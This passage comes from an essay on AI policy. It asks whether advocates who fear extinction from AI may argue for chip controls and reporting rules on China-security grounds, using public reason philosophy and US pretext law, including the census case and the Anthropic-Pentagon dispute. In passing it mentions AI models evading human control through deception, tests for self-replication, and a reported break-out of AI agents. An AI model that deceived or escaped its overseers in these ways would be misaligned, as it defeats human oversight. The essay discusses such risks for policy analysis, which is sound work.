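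The best evidence that concern about extinction influenced the controls comes from Jason Matheny of RAND. In March 2023 his advice to the Senate on AGI included keeping computing power from countries without democratic ethical standards. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he claimed at an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls". Given his 2007 paper, it is reasonable to infer that he was thinking about extinction, but he did not give it as his reason for wanting the controls on either occasion, and a China hawk would also make his remark about democratic standards. His claim also does not show that the officials who used RAND's work shared that concern.

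Some supporters outside government have stated both concerns publicly. "Superintelligence Strategy", for example, proposed that governments track advanced AI chips and keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has warned that AI systems might turn on humanity and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

The rest is inference from people's connections. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute, which started with money from Open Philanthropy, and that he later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that the offices hosting its fellows decide what they work on. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows are sceptical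 of export controls and effective altruism. We know from the fellowship that the fellow was in Banks's office, but not what the fellow believed or whether Banks listened. Banks also had his own reason to introduce the bill, since he has spent years arguing for a harder line on China.

### The charge that China is a cover

Opponents of the controls give the connections more weight. Nvidia applied David Sacks's idea of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to chips. While campaigning against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, it called the diffusion rule a self-defeating policy "based on doomer science fiction". Commentators who share this view point to Horizon's funding. The full charge is that people who fear extinction want less computing power in the world, can't win votes for that, and so let China hawks restrict it for them.

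The charge is partly true. Many people who fear extinction do want to limit computing power, and they can do more with the votes of China hawks. But a charge about motive is not, on its own, a reason to let the Chinese army have the chips. It also assumes that concern about China is insincere.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. On this view, a dictatorship with powerful AI and the AI itself are both dangerous, and chip controls reduce both dangers. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that need the chips. But he has stated both fears publicly, so anyone who works with him on chip controls can learn of them. The charge of concealment would better fit a staff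 member who has both fears but tells a hawkish senator about only one.

Fear of extinction and rivalry with China support the same export rule only in some circumstances. Suppose Beijing offered to stop training its most capable models and admit inspectors if Washington sold it chips for hospitals and weather forecasting. Someone worried mainly about extinction might well accept, while a hawk who wants to keep China weak would refuse. For now, both can support the Chip Security Act. The hawk wants to know where chips are to catch smugglers, and the other person may want to know because a future treaty to limit AI would be hard to enforce without that information.

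The GAIN AI Act is different because, if Nvidia is selling every chip it can make, giving American buyers priority moves chips from Chinese laboratories to American ones. A China hawk would welcome both the Chinese loss and the American gain. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence would benefit only if American developers are likely to be more careful with the chips than Chinese ones. An advocate who supported the bill without believing this would have strong reason to explain why, and her silence would make it more plausible that she was using one argument as cover for another.

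### The same charge against industry

The journalist Woodhouse makes a matching accusation against technology industry figures, arguing that they invoke China to avoid regulation and that some of them then help China get the chips. In a 2023 essay the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all, and Woodhouse notes that three of the five points in his plan amounted to not regulating AI. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, partly because it said complying with them would benefit China. Sacks has said that America should expect to stop being the world's leading country if it loses the AI race, but he wanted Nvidia to be free to sell China all but its latest generation of chips.

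Sacks answers that regulation would slow American laboratories, whereas selling chips would keep Chinese laboratories dependent on American hardware. Someone could sincerely believe both, but the dependence might not last. Woodhouse reports that China regularly buys fewer Nvidia chips than it is legally allowed to, because its government doesn't want to rely on American technology. If so, Sacks's case for selling is much weaker. However, China's smaller purchases also make legal sales less dangerous than Woodhouse suggests.

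Huang's record is harder to defend. He told CNN in 2025 that it ultimately didn't matter who got there first. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" and called this imperative for national security. He also told the senators that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly until recently. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but he did so under investigation, and his policy conclusion, that the world should build its AI on American technology, still favoured his company. When he added that America should get the most advanced chips first, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required something similar. Huang replied that he didn't know the details of the bill.

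None of this proves that Huang or Sacks is insincere. A financial interest is only a reason for suspicion, and so is a grant from Open Philanthropy. The charge of insincerity does more damage to industry because the same people made arguments that seemed to conflict. An advocate who fears extinction has a similar problem if she says America must win the AI race while hoping there is no race.

### The argument that winning makes things worse

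The race objection is the main reason why many people who fear extinction dislike this frame. It goes as follows:

1. An advocate fears that AI will escape human control, whoever builds it.
2. She persuades an official to keep chips from China by saying that the United States must win the AI race.
3. Restricting chips is only one way to win. The official now also has reason to build more data centres, remove rules that slow American companies and oppose any pause.
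4. Faster development leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, and rivals who see America hurrying will hurry too.
5. The advocate gets her chip controls, along with a greater risk of the disaster she wanted to prevent.

The argument depends heavily on what she told the official. "The Chinese army should not have these chips" is a reason to withhold them, but it has no bearing on how fast American companies should go. The official reasons of October 2022 were of this kind. At Huang's Senate hearing, Warren, who supports all three chip bills, said that the country needed "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and, in the same statement, that nobody should let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the same controls for a different reason. "Losing this race is not an option," he said (Hendrix,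 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Someone who accepted Warren's reason could easily support a pause, which would be hard to support for Scott's reason.

Even a senator who shares Scott's reason need not support everything people ask for in the name of the race with China. The Senate could have relied on OpenAI's argument that state AI laws would help China, but it voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, so other concerns can outweigh wanting to beat China. Arguing from competition therefore doesn't always lead to racing, though the objection is right that it gives opponents of any slowdown something to quote.

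Amodei responds to the claim that speed leaves less time by arguing that a country far ahead has time to be careful. If American laboratories were two years ahead, they could spend one year testing a dangerous model and still lead. The size of the lead is disputed. Sacks puts China only three to six months behind, and if he is right, a laboratory that paused for half a year would lose its entire lead. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead, so people who fear extinction can support them without wanting a race.

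A lead makes anyone safer only if those who have it use it to slow down. An official who supports chip controls because America must win will want to extend the lead, and will ask why a laboratory that is winning should stop to run tests. To see why, he would have to know that the lead was meant to allow time for caution. An advocate who has not told him about loss of control has given him only the part of the argument that supports going faster, so she cannot use Amodei's argument to answer the race objection.

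Huawei is also a problem for the advocate, perhaps a bigger one than for the hawks. A hawk might accept a stronger Huawei in ten years in return for a weaker Chinese army now. But the advocate values chips partly because so few companies make them that governments can keep track of them. If the controls push China into building a complete chip industry of its own, a future agreement to limit AI would have to cover factories that Washington can neither see nor influence, and it would need the cooperation of a government that had been shut out for years. China seems to want its own industry anyway, so the controls may only be speeding up its development, but she can't ignore the risk.

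The competition frame also tempts the aide to be dishonest in a way the bioweapons argument doesn't. She believed both reasons in her memo. Suppose she now works for a hawkish senator and writes that the United States must win the race to superintelligence. If she thinks whoever wins will lose control of it, she doesn't believe what she wrote, and she is lying to him. She could truthfully have written that China's army shouldn't have the chips.

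The lie would also hurt her cause. The senator votes for the chip controls on Monday, as she hoped. The next day, her rule on reporting large training runs comes up, and a lobbyist tells him it will delay every model from American companies by three weeks. He votes against it because his adviser has told him that America must win.

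## Whether officials must believe the reasons they give

The aide who told a hawkish senator that America must win the race was lying, because she didn't believe it. Political philosophers have proposed stricter standards for lawmakers than not lying. Many start from public reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes as the idea that the rules governing a society should be acceptable, in some sense, to everyone who has to obey them. They disagree about whether an official has to believe the reasons she gives, think them good enough to justify the law, or act because of them.

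### Reasons that others could accept

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Rawls thought that free people will always hold different religions and philosophies but still have to make laws for one another. When they argue about fundamental political questions, they should therefore offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. For example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn him at the stake, but nobody could expect him to accept them.

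Rawls called this a duty of civility. It binds judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office when they speak in public. It is a moral duty, because a legal one would violate freedom of speech. He also held that people use political power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for their actions are sufficient, and reasonably think that others might accept those reasons.

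By this test, an official must think that each of her reasons is true and that together they justify the law. The test doesn't cover her motives. Rawls did say that political values must not be "puppets manipulated from behind the scenes" by a comprehensive doctrine, his term for a religion or a whole philosophy of life. But the only evidence of such manipulation he accepts is an unreasonable ranking of the values themselves. If the public case for a law holds up, he doesn't ask what its author privately cares about most.

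He didn't ask anyone to hide a deeper motive either. Under what he called the proviso, people may bring their religion or philosophy into political debate at any time, as long as they give sufficient public reasons in due course. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had met this condition, even though they often used religious arguments. He sometimes recommended disclosure. In a dispute over public money for church schools, for example, each side may come to doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution, so he thought it wise for all of them to explain their deeper views. An adviser who says she left extinction out of her memo because politics should stick to shared reasons has misunderstood him, since he wanted people to add shared reasons to their own.

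### Believing a reason and being moved by it

In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), the legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman distinguishes between sincerity and candour in judges. Roughly, sincerity means believing what you say, and candour depends on how much you disclose. The aide's first memo, which gave bioweapons and Chinese theft as reasons for making developers report large training runs, was sincere but not very candid.

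Schwartzman later defended a sincerity requirement for political argument generally in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). A good argument for this requirement is that public debate is supposed to help people find out which reasons are sound. Someone who offers a reason she thinks is bad lends it her credibility and keeps her objections to herself. If she knows the subject well, she may be the only participant who could have explained what was wrong with it.

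The philosopher Robert Audi demands more. In *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society*, he points out that an argument can be religious in its content, grounds, motivation or history. Suppose a legislator who wants shops to close on Sundays talks only about tired shop workers, though he would never have thought of them if he didn't keep the Sabbath. His argument is secular in content but religious in motivation.

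Under Audi's principle of secular rationale, people should not advocate a law restricting others' conduct unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. His principle of secular motivation also requires that this reason motivate them strongly enough that they would support the law for that reason alone, though they may have religious motives as well. Audi worries that people resent obeying a rule when the reasons for it could never have motivated them.

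Critics reply that this worry supports only the first principle. If the legislator's argument about tired workers is good, it gives a shopkeeper a reason he can accept, whatever the legislator's motive. That seems right about the law, but it leaves open how to judge the legislator. The essay *Motive Matters* describes a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Reasonable people can oppose affirmative action, but nobody would call this man reasonable, even if he used their arguments.

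The aide's hidden motive is different because wanting humanity to survive is not shameful. Her senator can judge the proposed rule by the stated reasons alone, but he needs to know her motive to predict which amendments she will oppose.

### Agreement for different reasons

Philosophers who defend public reason disagree about whether a law must be justified by reasons that people share. Consensus theorists say it must, while convergence theorists say a law is justified if each person has a good reason of his own to accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. Gerald Gaus was a leading convergence theorist. Kevin Vallier's *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* also defends convergence, arguing that it shows more respect for individual liberty and for the differences between reasonable people. Convergence allows the aide to support the reporting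 rule because she fears extinction while the senator supports it because he fears China. Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements explain how people who disagree can reach a decision, whereas convergence is an account of when a law is justified.

Jonathan Quong, who defends the consensus view, objects that convergence invites insincerity, because it lets people offer each other reasons they don't accept themselves. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, argues that a sincerity requirement doesn't force anyone to use only public reasons. A non-Catholic can truthfully tell a Catholic that Catholic teaching supports a law. Gaus also defended a version of the sincerity requirement, so convergence doesn't permit deception.

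Rawls described a similar practice, which he called reasoning from conjecture, in which a speaker argues from what she takes to be another person's beliefs to show him that he can accept a fair political order without giving up those beliefs. He insisted that it must not be manipulative, and that the speaker must explain openly what she is doing and say that she doesn't hold the premises herself. Schwartzman later developed the idea and defended it against the charge of insincerity.

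The aide could use conjecture by telling the senator, "I don't much mind which country leads in AI, but you do, and you can't protect models you don't know about." Rawls meant conjecture to win people over to constitutional democracy, not to a reporting rule, but being open that she doesn't share the senator's concern would still make her argument honest.

### Whether hypocrisy helps

The social theorist Jon Elster has made the best case that an insincere argument can still do some good. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French translation of a 1995 essay, Elster (2005) asked why purely selfish people bother to argue. He assumed that everyone in an assembly is selfish and rational, though he admitted that this is unrealistic. Even these members would talk about the public good, because doing so might win over colleagues who have no stake in the matter and because others may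 disapprove of open selfishness.

People who hide self-interest behind public-spirited arguments can't use just any argument. If the rich propose a tax cut only for themselves and say that everyone will eventually benefit, people become suspicious because the argument suits the rich too well. The rich will do better by proposing a smaller cut that includes some poorer people, who then get something they wouldn't have got if the rich had simply used their power. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. He thought it made argument fairer than bargaining on average, though he acknowledged that this was speculative.

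One of his examples shows how limited the improvement can be. In the 1920s Yale wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but avoided an open quota after a scandal at Harvard. It announced that it wanted students from all over the country, which reduced the number of students from New York. The disguise constrained Yale, since a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee might now benefit, but the purpose was still antisemitic.

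The aide doesn't fit Elster's theory well, because her private reason is more impartial than her public one. She wants everyone to survive, but she argues that America should stay ahead of China. A selfish speaker who gives a public-spirited argument has to make his proposal more generous to match it. The aide also has to match her proposal to her public argument, but this moves her away from the impartial policy she started with, for instance by leading her to support a bill that takes chips from Chinese laboratories and gives them to American ones.

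Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, also described how public debate can make speakers less honest. Many members of the French assembly of 1789 spoke and voted against their convictions because they feared what would happen if Paris found out. The Americans who wrote their constitution in 1787 met in secret, partly so that they could change their minds without embarrassment. Secrecy had a drawback too, since delegates from the slave states hardly tried to defend slavery as right and simply threatened to leave. Elster recommended a mixture of private committees and public sessions. This supports telling officials about the risk of extinction from AI in private meetings first, where they can take the idea seriously without risking a headline, but it doesn't justify hiding the subject from them.

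He also argued that politics can't be entirely hypocritical, because selfish appeals to the public interest are "parasitic on genuine appeals". Nobody would gain by pretending to have principles if no one had any. The China argument works in Washington because many officials sincerely believe it. If they learn that some of the people making it don't believe it, they may start to doubt those who do.

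### Two memos

Suppose the aide now rewrites her memo to rely on China alone. She thinks the argument is weak but uses it because her senator is a hawk and she expects it to persuade him. The table compares this with her first memo, in which she believed both her reasons but was more afraid of extinction.

| Standard | First memo | China memo |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the reasons you give (Schwartzman) | Passes | Fails, if she presents the argument as a good one |
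| Think them sufficient (Rawls) | Passes if she thinks weapons and theft justify the rule by themselves | Fails |
| Be sufficiently moved by them (Audi) | Passes if she would support the rule for those reasons alone | Fails |
| Each person has a good reason of his own (convergence) | Passes | Depends on why she thinks the argument is weak |
| Accept the limits of your public argument (Elster) | Tolerates it | Tolerates it, if the argument constrains her |

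The first memo can fail Rawls's test even though every sentence in it is true. The aide may think that weapons and theft are real dangers but too small to justify the rule. She could check by asking whether she would still think the rule worth having if she learned that AI will never escape human control. If not, she is offering the senator reasons that she finds insufficient.

Audi's test is harder to apply. Suppose that an official, if she stopped worrying about extinction, would still think the rule worthwhile but would leave to work on malaria, because she always works on whatever seems most important. She passes on a lenient reading, because she would vote for the rule on the stated grounds, but fails on a strict one, which requires those grounds to explain her work. Too many people would fail the strict reading, since most people who campaign for one good law think many others are justified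 but do nothing about them.

For convergence theorists, it matters why the aide doesn't find the China argument convincing. If she merely doesn't share the senator's wish for American leadership, the argument may still give him a good reason to support the rule. But if she thinks it is weak because filing a report with the government does nothing to stop a thief, his reason rests on a mistake that she could easily correct. He only thinks he has a good reason, so convergence can't excuse her.

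If the China memo also cited bioweapons, and she thought that reason was sufficient, she would pass Rawls's test overall, but she would still be vouching for an argument she thinks is bad.

Rules about officials' sincerity also miss people who supply arguments but don't speak in public. Suppose someone gives a senator an argument about China that only she knows is weak, and he reads it aloud in the chamber, believing every word. He has met Rawls's standard, and so have the colleagues he persuades.

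### Extinction as a public reason

The aide would have a better excuse for leaving out her fear of extinction if it were like a religious conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes a standard view that religious reasons alone can never justify a coercive law, though some secular reasons alone can. A senator who doesn't share the aide's faith could do little with a reason that depended on it.

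Wanting people not to die doesn't depend on any particular faith. Rawls took his examples of political values from the preamble to the United States Constitution, including the common defence and the blessings of liberty for "ourselves and our posterity". He also held that a political society should see itself as lasting in perpetuity, so government has a legitimate interest in the institutions that sustain it from one generation to the next. By these standards, preventing human extinction is as public a reason as preventing floods. Disagreement about it is mostly about whether the danger is real.

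The most common objection is that the premises of the extinction argument are speculative. Rawls wanted public argument to rely on evidence and facts open to public view, and much of the case that AI could cause extinction consists of forecasts. Nobody can derive Kokotajlo's predicted date for automated AI research from published data.

A speculative reason can still be a public one. LeCun can examine the argument for loss of control step by step and say where he thinks it goes wrong, which he couldn't do with a private revelation. Anyone can read about the break-out of OpenAI's agents and decide how much it shows. Because the argument is uncertain, the senator has good reason to give it less weight or to prefer cheap rules to expensive ones, but he can't do either if he hasn't heard it.

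The objection is partly right. The public can't examine a forecaster's intuitive probability the way it can examine a test result. Nor can it examine evidence that only a laboratory or a security agency can see, such as the American testing centre's unpublished assessments. The aide should therefore describe the argument and the published evidence, and present any number as her own estimate.

Some philosophers set a stricter standard. The essay *Truth and Public Reasons* holds that even a truth can't be used in political justification unless it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Some well-informed researchers reject the extinction argument, but if expert disagreement were enough to exclude a prediction, the aide would have to delete the rest of her memo too. Well-informed people also disagree about how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon, and about whether chip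 controls weaken China or strengthen Huawei.

A better objection is that how much extinction matters compared with other harms can depend on a philosophy that many people reject. Rawls put secular philosophies on the same level as religions, and some effective altruists think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent trillions of future people from existing. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, which is serious but comparable to many other risks. Only someone who also counts the trillions would put it above almost everything else, and the senator doesn't have to count them.

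If the chance of extinction is 10%, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and philosophical differences hardly matter. Whether extinction can justify an expensive law to people with different philosophies therefore depends partly on how likely it is. An aide who puts the chance at one in three can explain her worry without any unusual views about future generations. Even if she holds such views, Rawls's proviso lets her mention them alongside her public reasons. She may still leave extinction out for practical reasons, for example because she expects ridicule or has only ten minutes.

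### Who owes what

Legislators have the strictest duty of sincerity, because they impose laws on the public, which can hold them to account only for reasons it knows about. They should believe the reasons they give for a bill and think those reasons sufficient. They needn't list every motive, but they should disclose any that would make them reject amendments their stated reasons would allow. Rawls confined the duty of civility to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and a rule on reporting training runs probably falls outside them. Others extend the duty to all coercive laws, which seems the safer choice for a bill whose supporters think human survival depends on it.

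A civil servant usually carries out other people's decisions. The reasons in a ministry's announcement are the government's, so the civil servant who drafts them doesn't have to be motivated by them or even prefer the policy. She does owe the minister her honest assessment, including how large she thinks the risk is, and she should refuse to draft a reason she believes is false. A senator's aide owes the senator the same candour. A civil servant who has the power to make the rule herself is in much the same position as a legislator, and a court may ask whether her stated reason was genuine.

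Outside advocates have the most freedom. Rawls excluded civil society and the media from his requirements, so a church or an AI safety group may argue from any doctrine and needn't offer public reasons. Its members still mustn't lie or mislead. An advocate who writes a legislator's bill or speech takes on more of the aide's duties, since the legislator will repeat the advocate's reasons as his own.

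Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials or advocates believe what they say. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman distinguishes expressive sincerity from discursive integrity, which is roughly a matter of standing by what one has said. Discursive integrity is easier to check. If an advocate says Chinese companies must not have advanced chips, others can see whether she also objects when those companies rent the same chips in Malaysia.

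## When an agency's stated reason is a legal pretext: the census case and the AI reporting rule

A Senate aide who keeps her main reason to herself answers only to her senator. If she moves to an agency and writes the rule herself, companies that dislike it can sue, and judges may strike it down because her stated reason was a pretext, meaning it was not a genuine basis for the decision. A rule similar to the aide's, on reporting large training runs, nearly became permanent. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed requirements in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

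### Why agencies must give reasons

Congress often passes a broad law and leaves an agency to work out the details. Voters can't remove the officials who do this, so the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets judges check their work. Under the Act, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", abuse the agency's discretion or otherwise break the law.

Two Supreme Court cases illustrate what this demands. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers had bought shares in their own company during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange the shares for stock in the new company, and said that earlier court rulings required this. The justices found that the rulings did not require it. They wouldn't consider whether the Commission might have had a better reason, because a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted.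 The Commission then reached the same result by relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and won in 1947.

The other case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a rule that would have made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seatbelts. President Reagan's highway safety agency scrapped it because most carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Court ruled that the agency should have considered requiring airbags instead. Under *State Farm*, an agency's decision also fails if it relies on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, or if its explanation contradicts its own evidence.

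Both cases are about the quality of an agency's reasons, so an official could meet their standard with a sound argument she didn't believe. In the 2019 census case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether such an argument was enough.

### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, Trump's first commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a US citizen. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau's experts had unanimously advised against the question, according to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts expected the question to put many immigrants off answering and the census to miss about 6.5 million people.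 Since the census decides how many House seats each state gets, the undercount could have cost Democrats seats.

The record showed that Ross began work on the question about a week after taking office, months before the Justice Department asked for the data. Nothing from that time mentioned voting rights. His staff looked for an agency that would request the data, and two offices turned them down. Ross then spoke to the attorney general, and the Justice Department sent its request in December 2017. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss a better way of getting the same data, the Justice Department declined.

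The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ross by five votes to four in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Constitution and the Census Act allowed the citizenship question, and he thought Ross could reasonably have preferred it to the bureau's alternatives. But he wrote that Ross's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived", in a passage reprinted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). Roberts was the only justice who agreed with every part of the opinion.

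Roberts wrote that a court may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones. An agency head may come into office with a policy in mind, sound out other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. The census case was different because the evidence didn't show that the stated reason was a reason for the decision at all. Roberts reached that conclusion without saying what Ross's real reason was.

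Judges usually read only the administrative record, the papers that the agency had before it when it decided, and don't question officials about their thinking. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows an exception when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Roberts thought that the trial judge, Jesse Furman, had ordered a wider search for evidence too early, but by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government had handed over enough additional papers to justify it. Courthouse News quotes Roberts as saying that it is rare for a court to review so extensive a record in a case like this, "and it should be".

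Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared a "Pandora's box of pretext-based challenges", as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues, who cast the other votes against Ross, would have ruled against him even if he had been sincere, because they thought the question would make the data less accurate.

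Thomas had a point, since almost every important rule has a political motive behind it, and its opponents will find emails that show it. Roberts answered that courts can't check reasons that nobody holds, and that judicial review would become an "empty ritual" if courts had to accept them. His opinion limits the damage Thomas feared, because a challenger must show that the stated reason was false, not just that the agency had another reason too.

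The Court sent the question back to the Commerce Department, which in principle could have tried again with a better explanation, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done in 1947. But the census forms had to be printed, and the administration gave up.

### Evasion of human control in the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered subjects ranging from civil rights to immigration. Section 4.2 told the commerce secretary to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop. They had to describe the training, how they protected the training process and the model's weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 1047, until the department chose its own threshold.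 For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that posed "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The definition's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

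So the order's text included loss of control. It also asked companies for the results of any tests of whether a model could replicate itself, which matters little to someone who worries only about terrorists. But it didn't mention extinction, and a reader of the definition would have learned that a model might deceive its overseers, but not how bad the drafters thought that could get. Two years later, SB 53 also described the kind of danger without conveying its size.

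### The Defense Production Act

Biden needed a law that let him demand the reports, and he used the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Presidents mostly use the Act to put the government's orders ahead of other customers', but it also lets the government collect information, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department had long used that power to survey industries such as semiconductors. Section 4.2 accordingly gave its purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure.

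In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that writes the chip export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. When the bureau announced the proposal, its examples of dangerous abilities were helping with cyberattacks and weapons.

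Republican legislators and free-market groups said that Biden was stretching the Act. They argued that it exists to supply the armed forces, and that Biden was using it to supervise a civilian product the armed forces mostly hadn't ordered. Unlike an industry survey, which ends, these reports would continue for as long as anyone trained large models. Congress had considered many AI bills but passed none that required anything similar. In March 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

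Supporters could reply that the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The rule would also have only collected information, without stopping anyone from training or releasing a model. Both readings of the Act are plausible, but the critics' position improved in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

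In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they called "dangerous". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never finished the rule.

### How a pretext challenge would have fared

Courts review only final rules, so nobody could have sued over the proposal. If the bureau had completed the rule, and a developer had claimed that national defence was a cover for fear of extinction, a court could probably have heard the claim. This is because the Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's procedural rules but not from its judicial review provisions.

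The developer would have had some evidence of pretext. Several people who advised on AI policy at the time were publicly worried about extinction, and RAND, whose president had written about it in 2007, had helped draft the order. But Roberts had told judges to leave alone unstated additional reasons of this kind. The government could also have pointed out that the order's own definition listed evasion of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, which makes it hard to call the concern hidden.

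A stronger pretext claim would have left extinction aside and argued that nobody at the Commerce Department doubted the Pentagon could get enough AI. On this account, officials wanted to supervise dangerous models and used the Defense Production Act because it was the most convenient law available. That may well be partly true. Yet Roberts had said that an agency head may ask lawyers to find a legal basis for a policy she already wants. To match the census case, the developer would have needed documents showing that officials thought the defence rationale was empty, or that they had arranged for somebody at the Pentagon to request reports it didn't want. No such documents are public. The pretext claim would probably have failed, and the developer would have done better to argue that the Act didn't authorise the rule, which doesn't depend on whether officials were honest.

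The aide, now working at the bureau, would be legally safe if she wrote the rule to stop weapons and theft, believed in both dangers, and feared extinction more. In practice, she would also be safe if she thought those two dangers were too small to justify the rule, though Rawls would object. She would be in trouble if she thought they were nonsense and had said so in an email. The law is therefore close to Schwartzman's sincerity requirement and doesn't apply Audi's, which asks what would have motivated her. The outcome also depends on written evidence, so an official who discusses her pretext only by telephone may satisfy a judge when a colleague who put it in an email would not.

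She can have a respectable legal reason to leave extinction out. Under State Farm an agency must not rely on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, so a cautious lawyer would tell her to keep to the purposes in the statute. But she can be candid and still write a safe rule, because courts usually uphold a decision based on several independent reasons if one of them is sound and the agency would clearly have acted on that one alone. She could justify the rule on the grounds of weapons and theft, add that the bureau was also concerned about models nobody could control, and state that the first two reasons were sufficient.

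### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the best-documented recent claim of pretext in AI policy, a company known for its warnings about AI accused the government in 2026 of using national security as a cover. The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act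 to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, although the second implied that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media about an hour later. He wrote that the company had "cloaked" itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism and that its "true objective" was a veto over military operations, the familiar charge that a safety argument hides something else. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government's real motive was to punish it for criticising the Pentagon in public.

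On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Applying the census decision, she wrote that the security reasons "appear pretextual", and she relied on several facts:

- An under secretary wrote the four-page justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The Supreme Court had let an agency act on a prior preference in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), but that agency had taken six weeks to reconsider.
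- The Pentagon had recorded no such concern about Anthropic before, although it had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a top-secret clearance.
- The justification changed. In mid-March the under secretary warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates, and it was by then undisputed that Anthropic couldn't reach a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems.
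- On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the same under secretary emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a new contract.

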